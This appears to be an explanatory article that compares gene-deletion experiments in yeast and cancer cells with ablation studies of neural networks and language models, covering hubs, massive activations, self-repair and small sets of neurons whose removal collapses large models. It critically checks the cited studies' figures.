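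An ablation can make a model more sensitive to context. Grant and colleagues added a number representing context to their small network. After the same intervention as before, the network answered A when this number was below 0.75 and switched to a third class, C, when it was higher. Without the intervention, a context value slightly above 0.75 would not have produced C. An experimenter who tested only low values would have missed the switch to C.

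### Choosing how much to remove

Most deletion experiments remove all of a protein, but biologists can also reduce its amount. *Partial gene suppression improves identification of cancer vulnerabilities* (Krill-Burger, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in 403 human cancer cell lines. For removal, it used CRISPR, which cuts the DNA and often disables the gene completely. For reduction, it used RNA interference (RNAi), which destroys many of the RNA copies that the cell uses to make the protein but usually leaves some.

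CRISPR identified 1,867 genes that at least 90% of the cell lines needed, meaning that disabling the gene killed the cells or slowed their growth. Under RNAi, only about 30% of these genes were still needed by nearly all the lines, and about half were needed much more by some lines than by others.

Complete removal hid these differences because it harmed almost every cell line. For example, cancer cells that lack the gene MTAP are especially sensitive to losing the gene PRMT5, and this was much clearer under RNAi than under CRISPR. Such differences matter for medicine because a drug needs to harm cancer cells more than healthy ones, and many drugs only partly block their targets.

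Partial suppression also misses some critical genes. CRISPR found almost twice as many genes as RNAi that were critical for only a few cell lines, including some that RNAi had missed because too much of the protein remained. The methods differ in more than dose, since RNAi can also suppress the wrong genes and CRISPR can leave some cells with a working copy. But for genes that nearly all lines needed under CRISPR, the RNAi results more often matched the effects of drugs aimed at the same proteins, which suggests that much of the difference comes from dose.

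An experimenter can weaken a unit in a neural network by mixing its original output with a replacement:

new output = α × original output + (1 − α) × replacement

The unit is intact when α is 1 and fully ablated when α is 0. If the replacement is zero, α = 0.5 halves the unit's output. Li and Janson use intermediate values when searching for circuits.

Suppose units P and Q each output 10 during some behaviour. The behaviour continues only if P's output stays above 8 and Q's stays above 2. Zeroing either unit stops the behaviour, so the two look equally important. Halving P's output to 5 also stops the behaviour, but halving Q's does not.

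The same example shows a weakness in the gradient estimates behind many attribution graphs. Lowering either output slightly from 10 doesn't change the behaviour, so the simplest gradient method would estimate zero effect for both units, although fully ablating either one stops the behaviour. Even a method that samples gradients at several points may miss a sharp threshold.

### Deleting a gene and ablating a unit

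A yeast strain with a deleted gene grows for many generations. During that time, the cells can change how they use other genes or acquire compensating mutations. The experiment therefore measures how well yeast can live without the gene after the cells have had a chance to adapt. Even in the cancer experiments, which are shorter, researchers counted the cells 14 to 28 days after disabling the gene.

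An ablated model usually can't adapt this way, because its weights stay the same and the experimenter measures its output immediately. Later layers may still offset part of the damage during the same run. An experimenter can also ablate a unit for a single token, restore it and run the same model again, which gives a cleaner comparison than one between two separately grown strains.

Retraining a model after an ablation makes the experiment more like a gene deletion. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, an image classifier, and then retrained it. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in an image. The network recovered most of its lost accuracy within one round of retraining, even after losing up to 80% of the filters in one layer. A unit can therefore be critical to a model even if the model could learn to work without it.

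## Does removing hubs damage a neural network more than removing other units?

The most direct test of the hub rule in language models comes from *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues. They silenced the hubs of five models and compared the damage with that from silencing equal numbers of other units.

The five models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and have between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The units were coordinates of the hidden state in a middle layer. Zheng and colleagues set 1% of them to zero on every token, or about nine coordinates in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They chose these coordinates in three ways: at random, by highest activation, and by highest degree in a correlation graph, which links coordinates whose values rise and fall together.

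Each model then answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. Silencing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and silencing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Silencing the hubs lowered accuracy the most in every model, by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8% from the smallest model to the largest.

In the two smallest models, most hubs also stay the same from text to text, so an experimenter can remove a fixed set instead of choosing new hubs for each question.

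Zheng and colleagues also zeroed the least connected coordinates in a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the bottom 10% lowered accuracy by 2.86%, and zeroing the bottom 25% lowered it by 11.73%. Removing 25 times as many coordinates did about a fifth as much damage as removing the top 1%. With the bottom 25% removed, the model still answered more than 51% of questions correctly, compared with 30% when they used WANDA, an established method of shrinking models, to choose what to remove. WANDA's designers built it to remove individual weights, so it may not be the best comparison for choosing whole coordinates.

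Comparing with a random 25% would be more useful. If only a few coordinates were critical, any method that avoided them would look good, whether or not degree mattered among the rest.

### Did all five models end up guessing?

Zheng and colleagues do not say whether a drop of 45.4% means 45.4 percentage points or 45.4% of the model's original accuracy. The larger drops in larger models therefore may not show that those models depend more on their hubs.

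The models' published scores help settle this. The table uses MMLU results for the untuned models in Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Parameters | Intact accuracy | Reported drop | Accuracy left if the drop is relative | Accuracy left if the drop is in points | Relative drop to exactly 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
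| 0.5 billion | 47.5% | 45.4% | 25.9% | 2.1% | 47.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 60.9% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% |
| 3 billion | 65.6% | 61.6% | 25.2% | 4.0% | 61.9% |
| 7 billion | 74.2% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 66.3% |
| 14 billion | 79.7% | 69.8% | 24.1% | 9.9% | 68.6% |

If the drops are relative, all five models finished within one percentage point of the 25% expected from guessing. If the drops are in percentage points, the models scored far below 25%, which could happen if a damaged model stopped naming any of the four options. But it would then be a strange coincidence that treating the drops as relative puts all five scores so close to 25%.

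The match is not proof, because Alibaba's testers showed each model five worked examples and Zheng and colleagues may have used a different set-up. The pruning results don't settle the question either. A model that scored 51% after an 11.73% drop would have started at about 58% if the drop was relative, or about 63% if it was in percentage points. The published score of 60.9% is between the two.

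The reported drops are still much more likely to be relative to each model's starting accuracy, in which case they are not evidence of an effect of size. A model that falls from 79.7% to guessing loses a larger share of its accuracy than one that falls to guessing from 47.5%. The increase in the drops with size would then reflect how accurate the models were before the ablation.

It would also mean the test hit a floor. Once a model is guessing, further damage can't lower its score, so removing half as many hubs, or just one, might have lowered it just as much.

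The floor doesn't explain why removing hubs did more damage than removing the most active coordinates, because a floor can only shrink that gap. Zheng and colleagues report a difference of more than 95.5% between the two for the largest model. If they mean that the drop in accuracy from removing hubs was almost twice as large, then removing the most active coordinates lowered accuracy by about 36%, to about 51%.

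### Which hubs did the damage?

Zheng and colleagues removed the hubs together, so the result cannot show whether each one matters. The random control doesn't help much, because a random 1% of coordinates has only a 1 in 100 chance of including any particular one. If a single critical coordinate happened to be among the hubs, the control would nearly always miss it.

An experimenter also cannot assume that the damage from removing a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested this by removing neurons and measuring the change in loss on a model's written-out reasoning. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding-sized disturbances alone could produce. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases,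 but the sum of the members' individual effects was a decrease in all 50 groups.

The effect of altering a single hidden-state coordinate should be easier to measure than that of altering a single neuron, because every later layer takes the coordinate as input. Zheng and colleagues altered coordinates one at a time in the smallest model to find coordinates specialized for particular subjects. Fixing coordinate 894 in layer 12 at various values changed the model's answers to science and engineering questions 3.57 times as much as its answers to social science questions. They do not report whether this coordinate is a hub, or whether altering single coordinates of higher degree did more damage.

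The main experiment also covered only one layer per model and one family of models. Zheng and colleagues partly addressed the second limit with a smaller experiment on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They zeroed 1% of its coordinates and asked it to count objects in computer-generated scenes. Zeroing hubs again did the most damage, followed by zeroing the most active coordinates, and both did far more damage than zeroing random ones.

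*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same ranking of hubs and highly active units on two sets of questions about images. It chose the top 1% separately for each example, so the result doesn't depend on a fixed set of hubs. These replications make it unlikely that the ranking is specific to Qwen2.5, but they also compare hubs with units chosen by activation size, which allows another explanation.

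### Hubs or massive activations?

Language models contain a few hidden-state values that can be thousands of times larger than typical ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined them in two sizes of Meta's LLaMA2. Setting these values to zero in one layer increased perplexity enormously, but setting them to their average caused no loss of performance.

The values vary little compared with their average size, so they carry little information about the particular text. The study concludes that they work as constant biases that later layers have learned to rely on. Setting such coordinates to zero in a hub experiment could therefore destroy a model's performance without removing much information.

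The rescaling step RMSNorm shows how this could happen, because it divides every coordinate by the square root of their average square. Suppose that a hidden state has 896 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the others at 1 or −1. The divisor is

√((1,000² + 895) ÷ 896) ≈ 33

so the ordinary coordinates shrink to about 0.03. If an experimenter zeroes the large one, the divisor falls to about 1, and later layers receive all the others about 33 times as large as before. The damage comes from what happens to the coordinates that the experimenter left alone.

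*House of Cards* (2024) finds that these values originate inside a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. The token that triggers them varies between models. In Mistral-7B, they appear at the first full stop, but move to the start of the text if it begins with a special marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies one layer in which they emerge and reports that the affected token then keeps a very similar hidden state through later layers, even when the input changes. An ablation in a middle layer could easily affect these values.

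In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues described "super weights", single weights whose removal can destroy a language model's ability to produce coherent text. They linked these weights to unusually large activations. Each is only one connection among billions, so a unit doesn't need many connections to be critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* also reports severe damage from silencing a few neurons.

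### How a large activation could create a hub

A shared spike on one token can also make two otherwise unrelated coordinates highly correlated. Suppose two coordinates vary independently over 1,000 tokens, each with mean 0 and variance 1, except that both jump to 100 on the first token.

The jump adds about 100², or 10,000, to the sum of products on the top of the correlation formula. It adds the same amount to each coordinate's sum of squares on the bottom. Ordinary variation adds about 1,000 to each sum of squares and almost nothing to the sum of products, because the coordinates are otherwise independent. So

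r ≈ 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.91

Without the first token, the correlation would be close to zero. A coordinate that reached only 30 on that token would still have a correlation of about 0.66 with one that reached 100. A coordinate with a massive activation could therefore become a hub by correlating with every coordinate that has an unusual value on the same token. It would probably be a hub in every text, since the hidden state of that token changes little between inputs.

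This would explain both why the hubs are stable and why zeroing them damages the model. It remains a conjecture for Qwen2.5, because Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of their hubs have massive activations.

In all five models, removing hubs did more damage than removing the most active coordinates. This counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that hubs are just the coordinates with the highest activation, because the two selections would then be identical and do equal damage. Degree therefore reflects something that the measure of activation used here does not.

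The coordinates that ranking by activation missed could still be ones that spike. A coordinate that is usually about 1 in size but reaches 100 on one token in 1,000 has an average size of about 1.1. A coordinate that stays at 3 would rank above it by average activation, while the correlation graph would favour the one with the spike. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether "highest activation" means the average, the peak or something else, so it is unclear whether this happened.

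Activation size may also be a weak baseline. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared the size of units' activations with their contributions to the output of a small network that predicted a chaotic series of numbers. They estimated each unit's contribution by removing many combinations of units. One unit was almost inactive but made a large contribution, because later operations greatly amplified its signal.

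### A fairer comparison

The best control would match the hubs for activation size. An experimenter could pair each hub with a coordinate of ordinary degree whose activations have a similar average, variance and peak, then zero each set separately. Zotenko and colleagues used the same logic in yeast when they compared essential proteins with nonessential ones that had as many partners.

Some massive activations would have no match, so the experimenter should leave those coordinates intact in both runs and test the remaining hubs. If removing these hubs still did more damage than removing their matches, activation size could not be the reason. If the difference disappeared, the original result would mostly be about a few extreme coordinates that happen to have high degrees.

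Replacing the hubs with average values would be a useful second check, but a single average for the whole text wouldn't work. If a coordinate is 1,000 on the first token and 0 on the other 999, its average is 1, so setting it to 1 everywhere would erase the spike almost as completely as setting it to 0.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses a design that avoids this. It covers several more families of models, including GPT-2, Falcon and OPT, and calculates separate averages for massive activations on the starting token and on other tokens. It calculates these averages from 100 samples of one collection of text and applies them to other collections. Applying this procedure to hubs would keep any constant that later layers rely on while removing the information the hubs carry about each text. Any hubs that were still critical would be critical because of that information.

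### Other ways of ranking units

Researchers had tried to judge units' importance from their connections before anyone built correlation graphs of language models. Curci and colleagues pruned neurons with low total incoming weights from their sparse networks. On one artificial data set, this cut connections from about 19,000 to about 2,700 and raised accuracy from 71.3% to 77.0%. On a set of clothing images, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.4%.

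These results suggest that neurons with weak connections are often dispensable. They do not show that the most strongly connected neurons are critical, because the experiments compared pruned networks with unpruned ones and did not compare removing weakly connected neurons with removing strongly connected ones. If a network has far more neurons than it needs, removing many of either kind might do little damage.

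*Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) treats a neuron's unusually high connection strength as only a hint that the neuron is important. The neuron might carry much of the information the task needs, or signals might just be unevenly spread across the network. Removing the neuron could help distinguish these cases.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of units instead of individual hubs. It uses independent component analysis, a technique borrowed from brain imaging. The technique treats the recorded activity as a mixture of signals that are as independent of one another as possible, then works out which units contribute to each signal. The units were the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in three language models.

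Masking certain key groups, which typically contained less than 2% of the units, significantly impaired the models. When Liu and colleagues started from the essential groups and added others, they matched the original performance with less than a tenth of the units. This resembles the finding that yeast depends on particular complexes, but belonging to a critical group is different from having a high degree, because a unit in such a group could have few strong correlations outside it.

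The groups' stability also varied between models. Liu and colleagues derived 10 template groups from 100 texts in each of four collections, then looked for matches in another 100. They counted two groups as matching if they shared more than 20% of the distinct units across both, so two groups of 100 units would need to share at least 34. Adding up the published counts gives 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in a Qwen2.5 model and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers suggest that larger models spread their processing across more groups, which short texts can't fully reveal. Until someone shows this, the stable hubs in two small Qwen2.5 models are weak evidence that all language models have stable hubs.

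*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) selected components by synergy, which is almost the opposite of selecting them by correlation. Two components are synergistic if together they provide information that neither provides alone, and redundant if they provide the same information. Removing highly synergistic components harmed language models more than removing redundant or random components with the same number of parameters.

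Strongly correlated units tend to carry redundant information, so this finding is in tension with the idea that high correlation marks a critical unit. Both results can be true if a hub's total includes many moderate correlations, or if the hubs' importance comes from massive activations. Depth may also have affected the synergy result, because synergy was highest in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. A comparison within a single layer would be more convincing. Still, matching the number of parameters is a stronger control than matching the number of units when units differ in size.

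### Testing hubs in networks that have them by design

A standard transformer has no hubs in its wiring, so researchers have tested hubs in simulated networks with uneven wiring. Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, simulated 1,000 neurons that communicate by brief pulses, as brain cells do. A few neurons had many connections and most had far fewer.

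Jagdev and colleagues then removed the top 7.5% of excitatory neurons, those that make other neurons more likely to fire, ranked by number of connections. Removing hubs also removes an unusually large number of connections, so they used two controls. In one, they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random. In the other, they kept all the neurons but randomly removed as many connections as the hub removal had destroyed.

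They measured how strongly the network responded when they briefly stimulated 20 neurons, and how well the neurons kept to a common rhythm when driven by random noise.

| What was removed | Peak response to the stimulus (pulses per neuron per second) | Peak rhythm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50 | about 20 |
| Random neurons | slightly below 50 | about 17 |
| Random connections | about 38 | about 13 |
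| Hubs | about 10 | about 11 |

Removing hubs did the most damage on both measures. It lowered the rhythm score by nine points, but removing random connections lowered it by about seven. The stimulus response fell by 40 points after hub removal and by only about 12 after random connections were removed. The network's rhythm seems to depend largely on how many connections it has, while its response to a signal depends much more on where they are. If random neurons had been the only control, both results would have looked like strong evidence that hubs are especially important.

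This experiment's design is a good template for tests of language models, although the quantity to match would be activation size instead of the number of connections. Its conclusion is harder to transfer because Jagdev and colleagues imposed the wiring and did not train the network on a task, so the network's dependence on hubs is weak evidence about what training produces.

*On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack* used a similar control but found the opposite in Hopfield networks, a different kind of network that stores patterns and can recall a whole pattern from an incomplete one. Hubs were important for memory, but removing them did less damage than removing the same number of connections at random. This may be because losing a hub concentrates the damage in one place, whereas random losses weaken the recall of every part of a pattern.

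Wiring also does not always show which units affect one another. *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022) studied networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the connections to the output. In a well-tuned network, units influenced one another largely regardless of wiring, which determined their influence only when the network was badly tuned. If the same holds for other kinds of network, a unit's degree would be least useful for predicting the damage from removing it in the networks that work best.

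Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed how this separation can arise in a network small enough to examine completely. The network had 19 neurons and played the arcade game *Space Invaders*, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Neuron 0, which represented the action "do nothing", had 11 connections. Removing the neuron and all its connections barely affected the score. Cutting only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection in the network.

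The loop normally kept neuron 0 quiet. Without the loop, a signal from another neuron drove neuron 0 so strongly that the player often stood still and got shot. Removing the whole neuron did no harm because it also removed the option of doing nothing. The number of connections a unit loses can be a very poor measure of the damage.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also estimated each neuron's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score across many combinations of removed neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest value, although removing it alone had seemed harmless. They then compared both measures with how much each removal changed the correlations among the network's neurons. Removals that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. Neither the correlations nor the single removals revealed the importance of neuron 0.

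## What does removing one part at a time miss?

Single ablations missed the importance of neuron 0 in the *Space Invaders* network. A single ablation measures what a network loses when one part is removed and every other part still works. If another part can do the same job, the loss may be close to zero even when the job is important.

Biologists ran into this problem first. According to *Power provides protection*, about two-fifths of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time with no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions. Some of those genes probably matter only in other conditions, and others have a backup.

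### Duplicate genes

The simplest backup for a gene is a second copy. A cell sometimes duplicates a gene by accident, and its descendants inherit both copies. An ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its entire genome, which is why many yeast genes still have a closely related copy.

In 2003, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues found that deleting a yeast gene was less likely to harm the yeast if the gene had a duplicate. They estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* notes a similar pattern in the worm *C. elegans*. But duplicates explain only some of the harmless deletions.

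*A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* measured how much a spare copy of a gene helps when both copies can fail. Researchers gave cells one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and then introduced random mutations. With one copy, 73.7% of the variants stopped glowing. With two, 59% did, compared with the roughly 54% (0.737 × 0.737) expected if the copies failed independently. A spare copy hides more of a gene's importance in a deletion screen, because the screen destroys one copy and always leaves the other intact.

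A backup may also have a different job in a healthy cell. *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* examines Hst1 and Sir2, two related yeast proteins that normally silence different genes. When Hst1 is missing, Sir2 partly takes its place. A biologist who deleted only the gene for Sir2 would see no change in the genes that Hst1 silences, and would have no reason to suspect that Sir2 can silence them too.

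### Synthetic lethality

Geneticists look for backups by deleting two genes from the same cell. Two genes are synthetically lethal if the cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both.

Most joint effects are less extreme, so geneticists compare the growth of the double mutant with what the single mutants would predict. Let normal growth be 1. Suppose yeast grows at 0.9 without gene A and at 0.8 without gene B. If the two losses have nothing to do with each other, yeast without both should grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The genetic interaction is the departure from that prediction:

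genetic interaction = growth without A and B − (growth without A × growth without B)

If the double mutant grows at only 0.2, the interaction is 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52, and A and B may be backing each other up. Interactions can also be positive. Suppose A and B each supply one part of the same complex, and losing either part stops the complex from working and lowers growth to 0.6. Losing the second part then does no further harm, so the double mutant still grows at 0.6 instead of the expected 0.36.

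Michael Costanzo and colleagues published a large map of these interactions in 2010. According to *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape*, its data came from 1,712 screens and contained 191,890 interactions among 4,415 genes. For a second map, described in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. Single deletions had identified about 1,100 genes as essential to yeast's survival, or roughly one for every 500 negative interactions in the second map.

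The second map also includes essential genes, which researchers can study by weakening them instead of deleting them. These genes were hubs in the network of genetic interactions. That is less surprising than the original hub rule, because an edge here represents two genes' joint effect on growth instead of physical contact. A cell with a weakened essential gene may be less able to compensate for a second fault, so that fault is more likely to slow its growth.

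### Genetic compensation

Some backups become more active only after damage. Many mutations place a stop signal too early in a gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy the cell uses to make the protein. Cells often detect and destroy the faulty mRNA before it produces a shortened protein.

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found in zebrafish and mice that the breakdown of a damaged gene's faulty mRNA can increase the activity of genes with similar sequences, whose proteins can make up for the missing one. The best evidence came from mutants that produced no mRNA from the damaged gene. With nothing to break down, they did not activate the related genes, and they had more severe defects. A biologist who studied only the mutants that compensated would have underestimated what the gene does.

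*Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes earlier experiments in which zebrafish embryos developed faulty blood vessels when researchers blocked the production of one protein. Fish with a mutation in the gene for that protein had working blood vessels and could reproduce. The mutants also resisted the blocking treatment, so its side effects could not explain the whole difference.

Compensation can depend on age and cell type. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human cells at an early stage of becoming neurons but not at a later stage. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* cites work in which older fish compensated for a mutation but younger ones did not. Cells break down mRNA outside the nucleus and keep their genes inside it, so researchers have also had to ask how a signal from that breakdown reaches the genes.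 AZoLifeSciences' *Scientists Reveal How Cells Offset Harmful Genetic Mutations* (2026) reports on a follow-up study of that connection by El-Brolosy and colleagues.

This mechanism probably had little influence on the yeast deletion collection. The consortium replaced whole genes, which left no faulty mRNA to destroy.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Language models can also have backups that become active only after damage, even though their weights stay fixed during an ablation.

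In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences like the one about Ann and Bob, where the model should predict the name that appears only once. Some attention heads detect that "Ann" appears twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from her name. Heads called name movers then copy "Bob" to the end of the sentence, making it the most likely next word.

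Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once. To their surprise, the gap between the model's scores for the two names fell by only about 5%. Other heads were now copying the right name. The researchers identified eight of these backup name movers, some of which had contributed little before the ablation.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off units at random so that a model cannot rely too heavily on any of them. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off. They also found that neurons in late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, but lower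 it less after an ablation.

Both are forms of self-repair, which compares what a unit contributes directly with what the model loses:

self-repair = unit's direct contribution to the correct token's score − measured fall in that score

If an attention head adds 3 points to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 1, changes in the rest of the model have offset the other 2. Ablation then measures only a third of the head's direct contribution.

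In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda examined how models compensate for a removed head. They ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of specially written sentences. One cause of the repair was the rescaling step before the output. Suppose the hidden state contributes 10 to the correct token before rescaling, of which 3 comes from one head, and the model divides everything by 5, giving a score of 2. Removing the head leaves 7, and dividing by 5 would give 1.4, a fall of 0.6. But the hidden state is now smaller, so the divisor might drop to 4.5. The score would then be 7 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.56, a fall of only 0.44. In this example, rescaling repairs about a quarter of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that it could repair up to 30%.

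Another cause was a small number of neurons that normally erase part of what a head writes. If a head adds 3 points to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2 points.

Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from text to text. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that removing a head raised the score the head had been helping to produce. If removing a single head has little effect, the head may therefore be useless, or it may be useful and later layers may have compensated for its removal.

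These studies used models that are now several generations old. Work on newer open-weight models in 2025 and 2026 has studied redundancy by searching instead for small groups of units that a model cannot lose together.

### Three neurons in a model of 72 billion parameters

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Lyu and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest of these searches. It covers 21 models from the Llama-3, Gemma, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

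To begin the search, Qin and colleagues give the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and make 100 noisy copies of it by adding random numbers to the starting hidden states. They rank neurons by how much their activations change, on average, between the clean passage and the noisy copies. Then they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

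Every model reached that point after losing between 3 and 45 neurons. The table gives perplexity on a separate collection of Wikipedia text for seven of the models.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.18 | 1,760,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9.75 | 96,400 |
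| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |

The paper's abstract mentions the 72-billion-parameter model and a perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude in the same sentence, but that rise occurred in Gemma-7B. The larger model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. "Collapse" also covers very different amounts of damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, masking even the top 1,000 neurons did not raise perplexity a hundredfold.

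After masking, three models with about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, and no longer produced readable text. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B printed a row of backslashes.

The critical neurons were also stable across inputs and related models. In one model, Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons from 16 passages in five languages. Removing the three neurons found in the tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B from the untuned version disabled it too, and removing the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B from two earlier Llama models of the same size disabled both.

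### What did the search count as a neuron?

Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total. Qin and colleagues put the number at more than 1.1 billion, which can't be a count of neurons in the usual sense. Even counting every output of every weight matrix in those layers gives only about 6.9 million.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* labels each neuron by its layer and position but never defines "neuron". It reports the three masked neurons as 0.26 in every 100 million, which implies a total of about 1.15 billion. Its conference slides describe shares of this size as shares of the model's parameters, but three out of 72 billion parameters would be a share about 60 times smaller. For both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 models, the implied total is a little under 170 times the number of matrix outputs. Perhaps the count includes each output many times, for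 instance once per token of some text.

Nearly all the critical neurons are in the final step of a feed-forward block, which turns the activations of the block's neurons into the numbers the block adds to the hidden state. Qin and colleagues treat the outputs of earlier steps separately, so a masked "neuron" is probably one coordinate of what one block adds. The result is still striking, but three such coordinates are a much larger share of the model than a reader would infer from the published rate.

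The location of these units also raises the possibility that they produce massive activations. Qin and colleagues argue that numerical outliers don't explain the collapse, because it is the same at three levels of precision. That rules out rounding errors as the cause, but a model can depend on a huge value at any precision.

Another of their experiments fits the massive-activation explanation better. They multiplied the outputs of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors. The intact model's perplexity was 5.54. Halving the outputs raised it only to 6.09, but cutting them to 30% of their normal size raised it to 2,194, and zeroing them raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their signs raised it to just 25.8. A reversed output is at least as wrong as a zero, but it is still large, so later layers may depend more on the size of these outputs than on the information they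 carry.

### Can simpler rankings find the same units?

Qin and colleagues compared their ranking with three alternatives in models of about 70 billion parameters. They masked up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation size, or by the size of the perplexity gradient. None of these did nearly as much damage as masking the 3 to 7 neurons their own method had found.

The failure of gradients makes sense if the critical neurons back one another up. A slight change to one would have almost no effect while the others still worked, so its gradient would be small.

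The failure of activation size is harder to explain, because Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used it to find neurons whose removal disables a model. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, so Llama-3.1-8B has 38,912 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 1,245,184 in all. They ran each model on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages. Within each matrix, they kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts. Zeroing 30 of these neurons disabled Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the models they tested failed when fewer than 0.2% of their neurons were masked.

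Ranking within each matrix may explain the different results. Typical activations vary between parts of a model, so a single ranking of all neurons could fill up with units from the part with the largest activations. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found a related problem in small image classifiers. How much a neuron's output revealed about an image's class was a poor guide to the neuron's importance across the whole network, but a useful one within a single layer.

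Ji and colleagues' results also show that a model can collapse with only a small rise in perplexity. After they masked 126 neurons in Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, its accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on one collection of web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. This model would have counted as working under the tenfold threshold that Qin and colleagues used. As a control, Ji and colleagues masked 126 random neurons in the same model, which also cut its score on a mathematics test from 94.2% to 63.8%.

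In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, Ji and colleagues replaced the neurons' outputs with typical nonzero values, and accuracy still fell to zero. This suggests that the neurons do more than supply a constant. But each neuron was held at one value for the whole response, which would erase a spike on a single token.

The number of critical neurons varies greatly between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* examined two models that take both images and text, each with about seven billion parameters. One collapsed after losing four neurons and the other after losing a few thousand.

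### Measuring the interaction

Masking a whole set cannot reveal how its members work together. In two of their smaller models, Qin and colleagues therefore masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
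| All four | about 1,590,000 |

Measured as increases in average loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the four single effects are 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011. They add up to about 0.091, which predicts a perplexity of 17.9 × e^0.091, or about 19.6, with all four neurons masked. The real effect is ln(1,585,571 ÷ 17.92), or 11.39. The interaction is the gap between the two:

interaction = joint effect − sum of the single effects = 11.39 − 0.09 = 11.30

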